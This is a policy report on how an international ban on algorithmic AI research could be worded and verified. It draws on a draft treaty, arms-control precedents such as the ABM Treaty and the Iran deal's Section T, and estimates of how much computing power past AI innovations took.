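# Verifying a ban on algorithmic AI research

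## What the ban would forbid and what inspectors would have to show

The proposed ban on algorithmic AI research would prohibit developing better methods for building artificial intelligence. Its advocates want an international agreement to halt or slow AI to include it alongside limits on computing power, because better methods let developers do more with the computing power they still have. No such ban exists, but there is a draft treaty, a catalogue of ways to check compliance, and some evidence about how AI researchers work.

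Checking compliance is the hard part of a ban on algorithmic research, because a better way of training a model may fit on a page, and a few people can sometimes work it out on a few machines. A large data centre is easier to detect because it has a building, a power supply and a record of chip purchases.

### Why a limit on computation wears out

The systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. The network processes examples, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its answers. Developers call the long first stage pretraining and everything after it post-training. They measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion FLOP a second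 at 16-bit precision. The H100 is also used as a unit of computing capacity. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents has the capacity of 16 H100s, whatever hardware it contains.

A new model can outperform the last one because its developers used more computation, better data, or better algorithms, such as an improved network design or training procedure. In this report, algorithmic research also includes methods for choosing and generating data. It mainly improves training efficiency, so developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

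A treaty that caps only computation therefore becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises g-fold a year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows what a cap of C × g^t would have allowed at signing. This product is the cap measured in effective compute, which is the computation in a run multiplied by the efficiency gained over a fixed set of reference methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes g = 3 from historical trends. After two years at that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. If a research ban held g down to 1.1, the same cap would be equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP after ten years.

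The parties could lower the cap each year for a while, but the size of cluster that needs watching would shrink just as fast. At g = 3, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below two after two years and to a fifth of one chip after four. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous as algorithms improve. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

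Assuming a constant g also leaves out sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold on its own. With g at 1.1, a single missed discovery of that size would loosen the cap as much as 21 years of slow leakage. An approach outside deep learning might need so little computation that the cap would hardly constrain it. The historical rate is also not a safe guide to the present one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though that error depends on computation as well as on methods.

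### The draft agreement

The threefold figure comes from the most developed proposal, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body, which this report calls the verification body, would run the monitoring. The proposal depends mainly on four numbers.

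| Limit | What it does |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Parties ban any training run above this size |
| 10^23 FLOP | Parties ban post-training above this size, including any further training of models older than the agreement |
| 10^22 FLOP | Runs above this size need advance reporting of code and data, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; smaller runs need nothing |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must sit in declared facilities under monitoring |

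The drafters call these numbers guesses. The highest is deliberately low; for comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training runs in the middle band could use only techniques from an approved list.

The limit on clusters and the limit on runs reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so an illegal run is very slow for anyone who stays under the cluster limit. Real runs are slower still, since chips rarely reach their rated speed. Better methods weaken this protection. If they become nine times as efficient in two years, the two-year job takes 81 days. After two more years at the same rate, it takes nine days.

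The research ban in Article VIII restricts four kinds of work: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered or unmonitored machines, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The second restriction protects inspectors' ability to detect training, since a model trained on many small clusters in different places never shows up as a large cluster. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

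A division of the verification body would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or banned. No party could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The drafters made this list long so that if a company in one country hired a researcher in another who operated chips in a third, all three states would be in breach.

How much the article forbids depends on a few adverbs. The 2025 draft covers an improvement to training methods if it would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. A sister version of *Article VIII*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits both words. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond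 machine learning. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors must judge how large an effect would be, perhaps before anyone has measured it. They would have less to judge under the sister version, but far more people to watch.

Article IX covers verification in less detail than the articles on chips cover theirs. Each state would create an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and take reports from people who made a restricted discovery by accident. Internationally, the drafters suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their employment, and placing auditors inside selected organisations. The companion text to Article IX would also track researchers' whereabouts.

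The argument that this might suffice depends on the number of researchers being small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. They think a determined intelligence service would notice a large hidden effort but might miss a smaller one, such as a few people pursuing an alternative to deep learning on ordinary hardware.

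One of the draft's assumptions is outdated. Its notes on chip monitoring say that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. A year later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The number of human experts limits the size of the problem only while humans do most of the work.

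### What company leaders have proposed instead

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The proposals that did gain attention in late 2026 are called "pacing", and they are less like a research ban than they may appear.

Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but asks for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI.

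Anthropic has adopted a small version of such a limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly short. A wait of any length only keeps researchers from using the new model, and they can still pursue the same ideas themselves or with an older model.

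OpenAI's leaders focus instead on how capable the finished model may be. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They prefer to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the post does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures, but noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code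 and solve scientific problems.

A ceiling on capability does not restrict algorithmic research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that companies under such a ceiling would still have reason to look for better methods, and would accumulate discoveries they could not yet use. Spies could steal this stock of discoveries, called an overhang, and a company that broke the limit could use it all at once. The factor g^t in the earlier arithmetic would still grow, though companies would not yet be using the gains. Larsen and colleagues support the ceiling anyway because it gains time, but they would much prefer it with an added limit on progress in pretraining methods. A pacing agreement with that addition would have to solve the same verification problem as a full halt.

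### Who might cheat, and the catalogue of checks

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses that problem directly. Scher, one of four people who wrote the draft agreement, presented the paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses the draft as a framework and leaves open exactly which research to ban.

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind. The first is a covert state project with excellent security and perhaps its own secret data centres. The verification body may not even suspect that the project exists. The second is an established laboratory such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very good at building AI, well known and generally law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps acting from conviction, who would either make slow progress with the help of many others, advance by discovering a new paradigm,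 or make no progress at all.

Each type of violator calls for different evidence. A declared laboratory can open its code and records, and inspectors must then judge whether they are complete. With a covert project, inspectors must first discover that it exists. The rogue researcher matters little for the slow leakage that g = 1.1 describes but a good deal for the sudden jump. The types can also combine, as when Scher describes a violator who tests ideas on a small secret cluster and then tries to slip the results into a big training run on monitored chips, because only those are powerful enough.

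Scher built the catalogue by drawing up a larger set of possible mechanisms from precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works, then dropping the least promising to leave 28. Eight target covert projects, with whistleblowers listed first. Twelve apply to declared organisations, starting with AI-assisted review of their code. Five check what declared chips are doing, and of these Scher favours examining training runs for new methods. The remaining three try to stop dangerous models and know-how from being created or spreading, which Scher acknowledges is more prevention than verification.

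The order within each group reflects an informal weighing of usefulness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and years of engineering. Scher ran no trials and the catalogue gives no measured detection rates, so it is best read as a specialist's survey of the options. Some entries, especially chip monitoring, still need a lot of development before anyone could use them.

Around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less than 8 H100-equivalents, according to a 2025 study by Peter Barnett that Scher cites. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. But Scher also notes that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. A researcher who wants to be sure an idea works therefore needs more chips, which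 makes the work easier to detect.

Making the research a crime would deter some of it. Scher guesses that the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce a yearly factor of 3 to about 1.12 (3 to the power 0.1), close to the slow case worked out above. That assumption is generous, because the people who carry on may be the ablest, have a state behind them, or hand the work to AI systems that no statute deters. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge because, once AI can do the research, a covert project needs chips but hardly any experts.

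On whether all this adds up to a verifiable ban, Scher remains uncertain, and sees grounds for both optimism and pessimism.

### Detection, false alarms and warning time

Scher uses "verification" for anything that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules. This is the right kind of standard because no inspector can prove that nobody had a forbidden idea. An inspector might be able to show that a violation large enough to matter would probably have come to light by now. Inspectors would be making this case to a rival. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body may not withhold anything from either.

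Such a claim has to give the chance of detection over a stated period. Suppose, as an invented figure, that all methods together have a 5 percent chance each month of exposing a given covert project, independently of the months before. The chance of exposing it is then 71 percent over two years but 14 percent over three months. Two years is roughly how long 16 H100s take to perform 10^24 operations, and three months is roughly how long they take to do the equivalent job once better methods need only a ninth of the computation. Undetected algorithmic progress therefore reduces both the computation needed to build the forbidden model and the time available to catch whoever is building it.

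The methods must also rarely flag innocent people. If a yearly screen of the 5,000 or so technical staff at leading companies wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would produce 50 false suspects a year. The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) a year on any one party's territory. False alarms could use up that allowance. Worse, a run of them would push leaders toward abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of doing so against the danger of a rival's secret project.

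Inspectors would also have to detect violations early. They can switch off an illegal cluster when they find it, but they have no way to undo a discovery, and whoever has it can copy it to another country in seconds. They would therefore need to catch algorithmic research while it is still a series of experiments, or at the latest before someone uses the result in a large training run. How early they can do so depends partly on whether the rule forbids something an inspector can recognise in unfinished work.

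## Writing a rule whose breach can be seen

Suppose a researcher thinks of a better optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how far to adjust each parameter. She uses eight chips to test it on a small model, finds the model learns in fewer steps, and writes up the result. A year later her company uses the optimiser to train a large model. A ban could apply at any of four points: when she sets out to improve training, when she finds an improvement, when she runs an experiment above a set size, or when the company puts an unapproved technique into a large run. At each point, inspectors would need different evidence and violators would have different excuses.

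### Banning a purpose or a result

A rule based on purpose would forbid work intended to make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would look for evidence of that intention in contracts, budgets, job descriptions and research proposals. The accused would say that the work had another aim, such as a better model for drug discovery, and that they had not expected any wider use.

Soviet negotiators tried a rule of this kind in 1985. Two years earlier President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, and Moscow wanted to ban the development of space weapons, "including scientific research". The CIA's 1986 paper *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* describes how the negotiators tried to separate basic and exploratory research, which could continue, from "purposeful" research, which was done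 under military contract to create a particular weapon. Inspectors can at least ask for a contract. But Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, acknowledged how hard it would be to verify a ban on writing papers inside a laboratory. The Soviets also seem to have concluded that the demand was hurting them politically, since few people in the West took a ban on scientific work seriously. By the spring of 1986 their proposals no longer mentioned research. AI companies would leave inspectors even less evidence, because they pay for their own research and need no outside contract.

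A rule about results would depend on whether the new method is better, regardless of the researchers' motives. Both versions of Article VIII take this approach in part. To apply such a rule, inspectors would have to train models with the old and new methods and compare them, which is the same experiment the ban forbids. The accused could also say that the gain disappears in larger models, which, as Scher notes, often happens.

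Under the 2025 draft, the accused could also argue that the gain is not "dramatic". If gains multiply, 23 separate improvements of 5 percent add up to slightly more than a threefold gain, which is a full year's progress at the historical rate, yet none of them looks dramatic on its own. The sister version avoids this by covering improvements of any size, but it would also cover an engineer who makes training 1 percent faster by fixing a bug. Under either version, a result exists only after the experiments have succeeded, which is late for an inspector who wants to prevent it.

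### The line at field testing

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, banned work on some types of defence only from the stage at which it could be seen from outside. As the State Department (1972) explained when it submitted the treaty to President Nixon, Article V prohibited the development, testing or deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It did not prohibit research, and American negotiators took "development" to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. The Soviet side went along with this reading, though the two governments never sought a formal definition. Each side would check the other by national technical means, such as satellites, which can observe a test range but not the inside of a laboratory.

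The equivalent for AI would be a ban on experiments above a set size. Inspectors would look for chips running such experiments. A violator would say that the experiment fell below the limit, that ten small runs were separate experiments, or that the chips were serving customers.

A rule that draws the line at a visible test works best when hidden research is useless without that test. Mikhail Gorbachev argued that if missile defence work stopped before outdoor testing, interest in all the later stages would disappear. Nobody would rely on an interceptor that had never flown. But researchers can show much of an optimiser's value in hidden tests on a handful of chips, so this kind of rule works less well for algorithmic AI research.

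Governments can also disagree about what a rule covers, even when a breach would be easy to see. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty's limits on development and testing did not cover new technologies such as lasers. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* defends this "broad" reading. It argues that the treaty described missile defences as consisting of the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars used in 1972, and that a separate agreed statement discussed future systems, so the parties must have expected someone to develop them. The State Department, however, had told Nixon that the treaty defined a defence by its function, and that the three components were only what such systems "currently" consisted of. But the department's passage on future systems mentioned a ban on deploying them, not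 on developing them, which left some room for the broad reading. All but one of the treaty's American negotiators rejected that reading, and the administration went back to the older one for the time being, without conceding that the broad one was wrong.

The two camps largely agreed on when development starts, which the Heritage paper also puts at the start of testing, but they disagreed over which devices the treaty covered. Scher and colleagues anticipate the same problem with AI. If an agreement prohibited only machine learning, they warn, researchers might race ahead with new approaches that fall outside the definition.

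Names for stages of work also cause problems. Soviet engineers built mockups of a weapon after the government had approved full-scale development, while American engineers often built them before. A ban on mockups would therefore have stopped the Americans at an earlier stage, and the CIA thought the Soviets had drawn their line based on how they built weapons. Similarly, according to a note to *Article VIII*, AlphaGo, the state-of-the-art Go program in 2016, does not fit neatly into today's division between pretraining, post-training and inference (running a finished model).

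In 1986 Moscow proposed banning mockups inside laboratories as well. Satellites could not verify compliance with such a ban, so Moscow had to offer to open the laboratories to American inspectors.

### A list of approved techniques

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues rely on a list of approved techniques that the verification body maintains. Inspectors must check the code against this list before a run begins. The ABM Treaty similarly banned the deployment of every missile defence except those it specifically allowed.

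Allowing only listed methods makes a breach much easier to prove. An inspector who finds an unlisted optimiser in the code does not have to show that it is better than the old one or was meant to be. A list of approved methods is also fairly safe to publish, since it contains only what people already know, whereas a list of forbidden methods would reveal which ideas are promising.

Someone accused of using an unlisted technique would answer that it is on the approved list under a broader name. If an entry is as broad as "adaptive optimisers", a newly invented optimiser probably passes. If it specifies the exact code, engineers need permission for every repair. The draft reduces this burden a little by having the verification body approve some small changes in advance, which developers then report as they make them. A discovery that combines two approved techniques is harder to handle, because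 the list would have to cover combinations and settings as well as names. Violators would also have a reason to mislabel their runs as work on medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, because the verification body may grant exceptions for these.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP do not have to follow the list. A small test of a new optimiser could still count as banned research under Article VIII, but nobody has to show it to an inspector. The list can still keep the optimiser out of large declared runs.

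### The Iran deal and the missing inspection clause

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further than the ABM Treaty and banned some research outright. Section T of *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists four things that Iran will not do. It will not develop or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It will not work on systems that detonate explosives at many points, on cameras and X-ray machines suitable for recording such explosions, or on neutron sources driven by explosives. The Joint Commission, a forum of the parties, could approve detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring, but there was no such exception for computer models.

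A flat ban makes accusations simpler. The Brookings commentary *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017), whose author had confronted foreign governments over Iranian nuclear activities, points out that the restricted technologies had no accepted use without the commission's approval. Any sign of unapproved work would therefore be a serious breach, and the accuser would not have to argue about Iran's intentions.

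But the negotiators did not specify how anyone would check compliance. Elsewhere in the annex, Iran agrees to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of certain centrifuge parts and let inspectors count and number them. Section T contains no such duty and does not mention the agency. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited," in an interview carried in VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Section T was outside the agency's competence, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*.

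In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) replied that the deal and a UN Security Council resolution plainly gave the agency the job. The agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 percent of the work with its ordinary powers, and nobody had credibly accused Iran of breaking the section.

*Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Albright and Heinonen, 2017) called for Iran to declare its relevant equipment and sites, and for inspectors to visit regularly without waiting for a tip, as they do at an enrichment plant. Iran had once bought two Russian-made high-speed cameras through a German broker, and the public record did not show whether anyone had approved their use or even asked about them. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading. He also opposed the detailed technical specifications the agency wanted, because they might in effect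 permit work just under the thresholds.

Blanc is right about a rule made only of thresholds, but a rule can include a general ban as well. A false declaration can also help inspectors. If they find a camera that Iran left off its list, the omission is itself evidence.

Neither side had much to say about computer models, the part of Section T closest to algorithmic research. Albright and Heinonen's examples are cameras, detonators and the sites that might hold them. For modelling, they suggest a written declaration that inspectors would then verify. If Iran resisted a visit to an undeclared site, the deal's procedure could take 24 days, long enough to remove files. The draft AI agreement requires access within 24 hours of its council calling for a challenge inspection. It also names the body that will verify the research ban, so Russia's objection would not apply. Like Section T, though,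 it imposes few duties. It only suggests ways to check on research, and leaves the verification body to choose among them and work out the details.

### Four hard cases

Some useful, ordinary work falls close to any of these lines. A rule about purpose would allow all four cases below if the researchers were honest, while a broad rule about results could prohibit all four.

**Faster inference software.** A company speeds up the software that runs its existing model for customers. The operative text of the 2025 draft restricts methods for training general-purpose AI, which seems to exclude this work, but the notes to the same article say that the ban must cover inference algorithms too. The sister version covers the efficiency of "deployment, or use", but only for methods used to create frontier models, and the 2025 draft's definition of those methods excludes any that do not change a model's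 parameters. A lawyer could therefore argue either that the software is banned or that it is allowed. Inference is also hard to separate from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at each problem and learns from how they turn out, so faster inference also makes training cheaper. The most workable answer is probably to allow such software for serving customers and require approval before anyone uses it in a large training run.

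Developers filter training data to remove images of child abuse, and no agreement would want to stop them. A similar filter that removes dull or repetitive text can make the model more capable. The draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, but an inspector who reads the filter's code cannot easily tell how much it helps. Scher suggests limits that inspectors can check by counting or identifying things, such as how much of the data AI may generate, which models may generate it, and what subjects it covers. Scher also floats a 5 percent cap on computer code to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Limits like these are much easier to check than "improvement", but they would miss a developer who became better at choosing human-written text.

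**Interpretability.** Researchers in this field study how a model works inside. They might find that a third of a network's parts do almost nothing, which points to a design that needs less compute. Their aim is lawful, and the halt is meant to give this kind of safety research time, so banning the whole field would defeat the purpose. The field fits better in the controlled category, but its papers would be hard to review, because an expert might infer the more efficient design from the results even if the paper never mentions it.

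A student repairing a program might accidentally discover a way to make the model train twice as fast. Under Article IX, the student would report the discovery to a national agency, which would pass it to the verification body's research division. Every party has a representative in that division, and the body may not withhold anything from the United States or China. An honest report could therefore give the discovery to the two governments best placed to use it. Sealing the technical details would help, but would require an exception to the rule against withholding information from those governments.

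American nuclear law offers an uneasy precedent for controlling accidental discoveries. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons has been secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

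### Duties to declare, register and report

Inspectors can avoid some of these arguments if the agreement also creates duties that are easy to check. Suppose high-risk laboratories must register their research plans in advance, as Scher proposes. An inspector who finds the optimiser experiment can look for it in the register. If it is missing, the laboratory has broken the rules whether or not the optimiser is any good.

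Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidents, but also to remove excuses. If banned work goes ahead, either the verification body misjudged a plan it had seen or somebody avoided registering, which would be a flagrant violation. Hospitals and universities already submit studies on human subjects to review boards, and Scher thinks automation could make the equivalent review for AI research much faster. The weak point is that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. A plan to "study training stability" could cover work on the optimiser and much else.

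Declarations would work in a similar way. Organisations with the skills and resources for banned research would have to identify themselves and accept monitoring, so an undeclared laboratory doing such work would be in breach before anyone examined its methods. Albright and Heinonen's call for a baseline also applies here, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and one caught with an unfamiliar technique could say it had discovered it before the ban. To rule out that defence, each company would have to deposit a dated record of its methods when the agreement began. Companies would hate this, since the record would contain their most valuable trade secrets.

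Before publishing, researchers would submit their results to the verification body, which would check them for banned material, perhaps with automated classifiers. Computer scientists often post code publicly while they work, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop. The review would limit how far a discovery spreads but would not detect a group that never meant to publish.

If researchers had to report accidental discoveries, one who kept quiet could no longer use the excuse that the discovery was unplanned. The rule would need to promise immunity to those who report promptly. Otherwise, a student who happened to write a faster program would have good reason to say nothing about it, whether they deleted it or kept it.

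Researchers unsure about a project could also ask the research division for a ruling, which would make it harder for them to claim confusion later. The ABM Treaty had a comparable forum for governments, the Standing Consultative Commission, where one side could raise an ambiguous activity and the other could volunteer an explanation. The commission did not prevent the 1985 dispute over the meaning of the treaty itself.

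### The boundary nobody has drawn

An obvious objection to the draft agreement is that it has a committee decide which AI research is dangerous, then bans whatever research the committee names. The draft does not say which restricted research would be banned and which only controlled, and the drafters have conceded that they do not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

Scher and colleagues defend their approach in the draft by saying they expect the restricted categories to need updating as methods change. They compare the research division to the US nuclear agency that decides, case by case, what counts as a weapons secret. In an emergency, the head of the verification body could change the categories immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Either government could therefore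 use its veto to let a new restriction expire if its companies were ahead in the restricted technique.

This is a fair reason to have a committee, but it does not help an inspector who has to prove a breach of a boundary that might shift next month. The approved list has less of this problem, because nobody can start a run above 10^22 FLOP until the list exists, and people who want to train models will press for clear entries. There is no similar pressure to clarify the rule for small experiments, so it would probably end up clearest for large training runs and vaguest for work on a few chips, where many new methods begin.

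## Detecting experiments through the chips they use

Experiments require chips, electricity and time, however vague the rule is. Inspectors may therefore be able to detect someone testing an idea, even though they can't observe the idea itself. Their chances depend first on the size of the experiment.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing power it takes to find a better algorithm. Barnett, a colleague of Scher's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training in detail. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations that the developers used in these models or their predecessors. These innovations include the transformer, the AdamW optimiser, a way of splitting text into pieces, a filter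 for duplicate lines, lower-precision arithmetic, and several schemes for dividing a training run among many chips.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated two quantities from the paper that introduced it. The first is the total number of operations in the paper's experiments, counting every model the researchers trained, including versions with one component removed to test its effect. The second is hardware capacity, the combined rated speed of the chips. For the transformer, the experiments add up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers ran them on eight older NVIDIA chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

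Barnett needed both estimates because some work takes many chips but few operations. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of computation. Most of the nine produce the same mathematical result as an older method more efficiently, so researchers could show that they worked by running the program briefly on enough machines, without training a whole model. ZeRO, a scheme for dividing a training program's memory among chips, took hardly any operations but needed about 50 H100-equivalents.

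About half of the innovations took no more than roughly 10^21 FLOP, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half used less than 8 H100-equivalents. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

The figure for operations is more reliable than the figure for chips, because Barnett gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 13 used less than eight H100-equivalents. Of the other 13, ten took more than 10^22 FLOP, so their developers probably had large clusters. The share of developers who worked on small clusters may therefore be well under half. This matters less than it seems, because someone with fewer chips can often run the same experiment for longer.

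Barnett's estimates also leave out failures, which researchers rarely publish. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, and each failure uses as much computing power as a success, an innovation takes ten times the published amount. The estimates also omit later work that confirmed an idea in bigger models, everything that companies such as Anthropic and Google keep secret, and all methods for post-training. On the other hand, the researchers may have used more computing power than they needed, because they had plenty and little reason to save it. Under a ban they would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner, and look for ideas that take little computing power to test.

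Innovations have also come to require more computation. Among those that took more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a limit of 16 chips would seriously hinder research. But Barnett also finds that researchers with more hardware use more operations. Some of the growth may only reflect AI companies having more money, in which case a researcher with less could still make discoveries using little computation.

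### What fits on sixteen chips

At a realistic 40 percent of their rated speed, the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4). Barnett's estimates show how many of the 36 innovations needed no more operations than these chips could perform in a given time.

| Total operations | Time on 16 H100s at 40 percent of rated speed | Innovations whose published experiments took no more (of 36) |
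|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 days | 18 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 29 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 36 |

The published experiments behind the transformer would take less than two hours to run. All the experiments behind the 18 innovations that needed the least compute total 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP and would take four and a half days. The experiments for the 24 that needed the least would take 34 days, and those for the whole set would take more than seven years.

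These times do not reflect the need to run many chips at once. Eight of the innovations used more than 16 H100-equivalents, and all eight help developers fit large models into memory or spread them over many chips. Most of them would be of little use to a small group, but they would be very useful to a state trying to get the most out of a large secret data centre, where it could also test them.

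Small tests can therefore stay hidden. A violator who stays under the chip limit can try an idea every couple of days, and could complete a successful experiment of typical size within three weeks even with ten failures for each success. A convincing demonstration at 10^24 FLOP would take five years under the limit, which is too long to wait. Finishing in three months would take about 325 H100s, 20 times the limit, but these would still fit in a modest building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would need other clues.

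A treaty could limit operations instead of chips. Barnett gives the example of a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, a sixteenth of what 16 H100s can do. But such a budget requires either chips that count their own operations or researchers who work only on shared, supervised machines. Either would subject small clusters to the monitoring that the draft agreement deliberately exempts them from.

### Does computing power limit research?

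Barnett's figures show how much compute past experiments used, not whether a researcher with more ideas but no more chips would make faster progress. If progress is limited mainly by experiments, monitoring chips restrains research even when the researchers are brilliant or numerous. But enough talented researchers might make a lot of progress with a small cluster if good ideas are what's scarce. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says the answer depends partly on whether the most important improvements already work in small models or show their value only in large ones.

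Economists have a standard way to express the question. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. Research output is then

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where γ is the weight on computing power and ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. If ρ is negative, they are complements. Adding labour to a fixed set of chips then helps less and less, and output approaches a ceiling. Researchers often report the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). Values above one mean substitutes and values below one mean complements.

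Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They checked whether the firms bought more computing power per employee when chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The firms bought much more, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing power quite well.

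The two economists then tried a second model, based on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

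Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model calculates the number of large experiments by dividing research computing power by training computing power, so the assumption makes this number the same for every firm and year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

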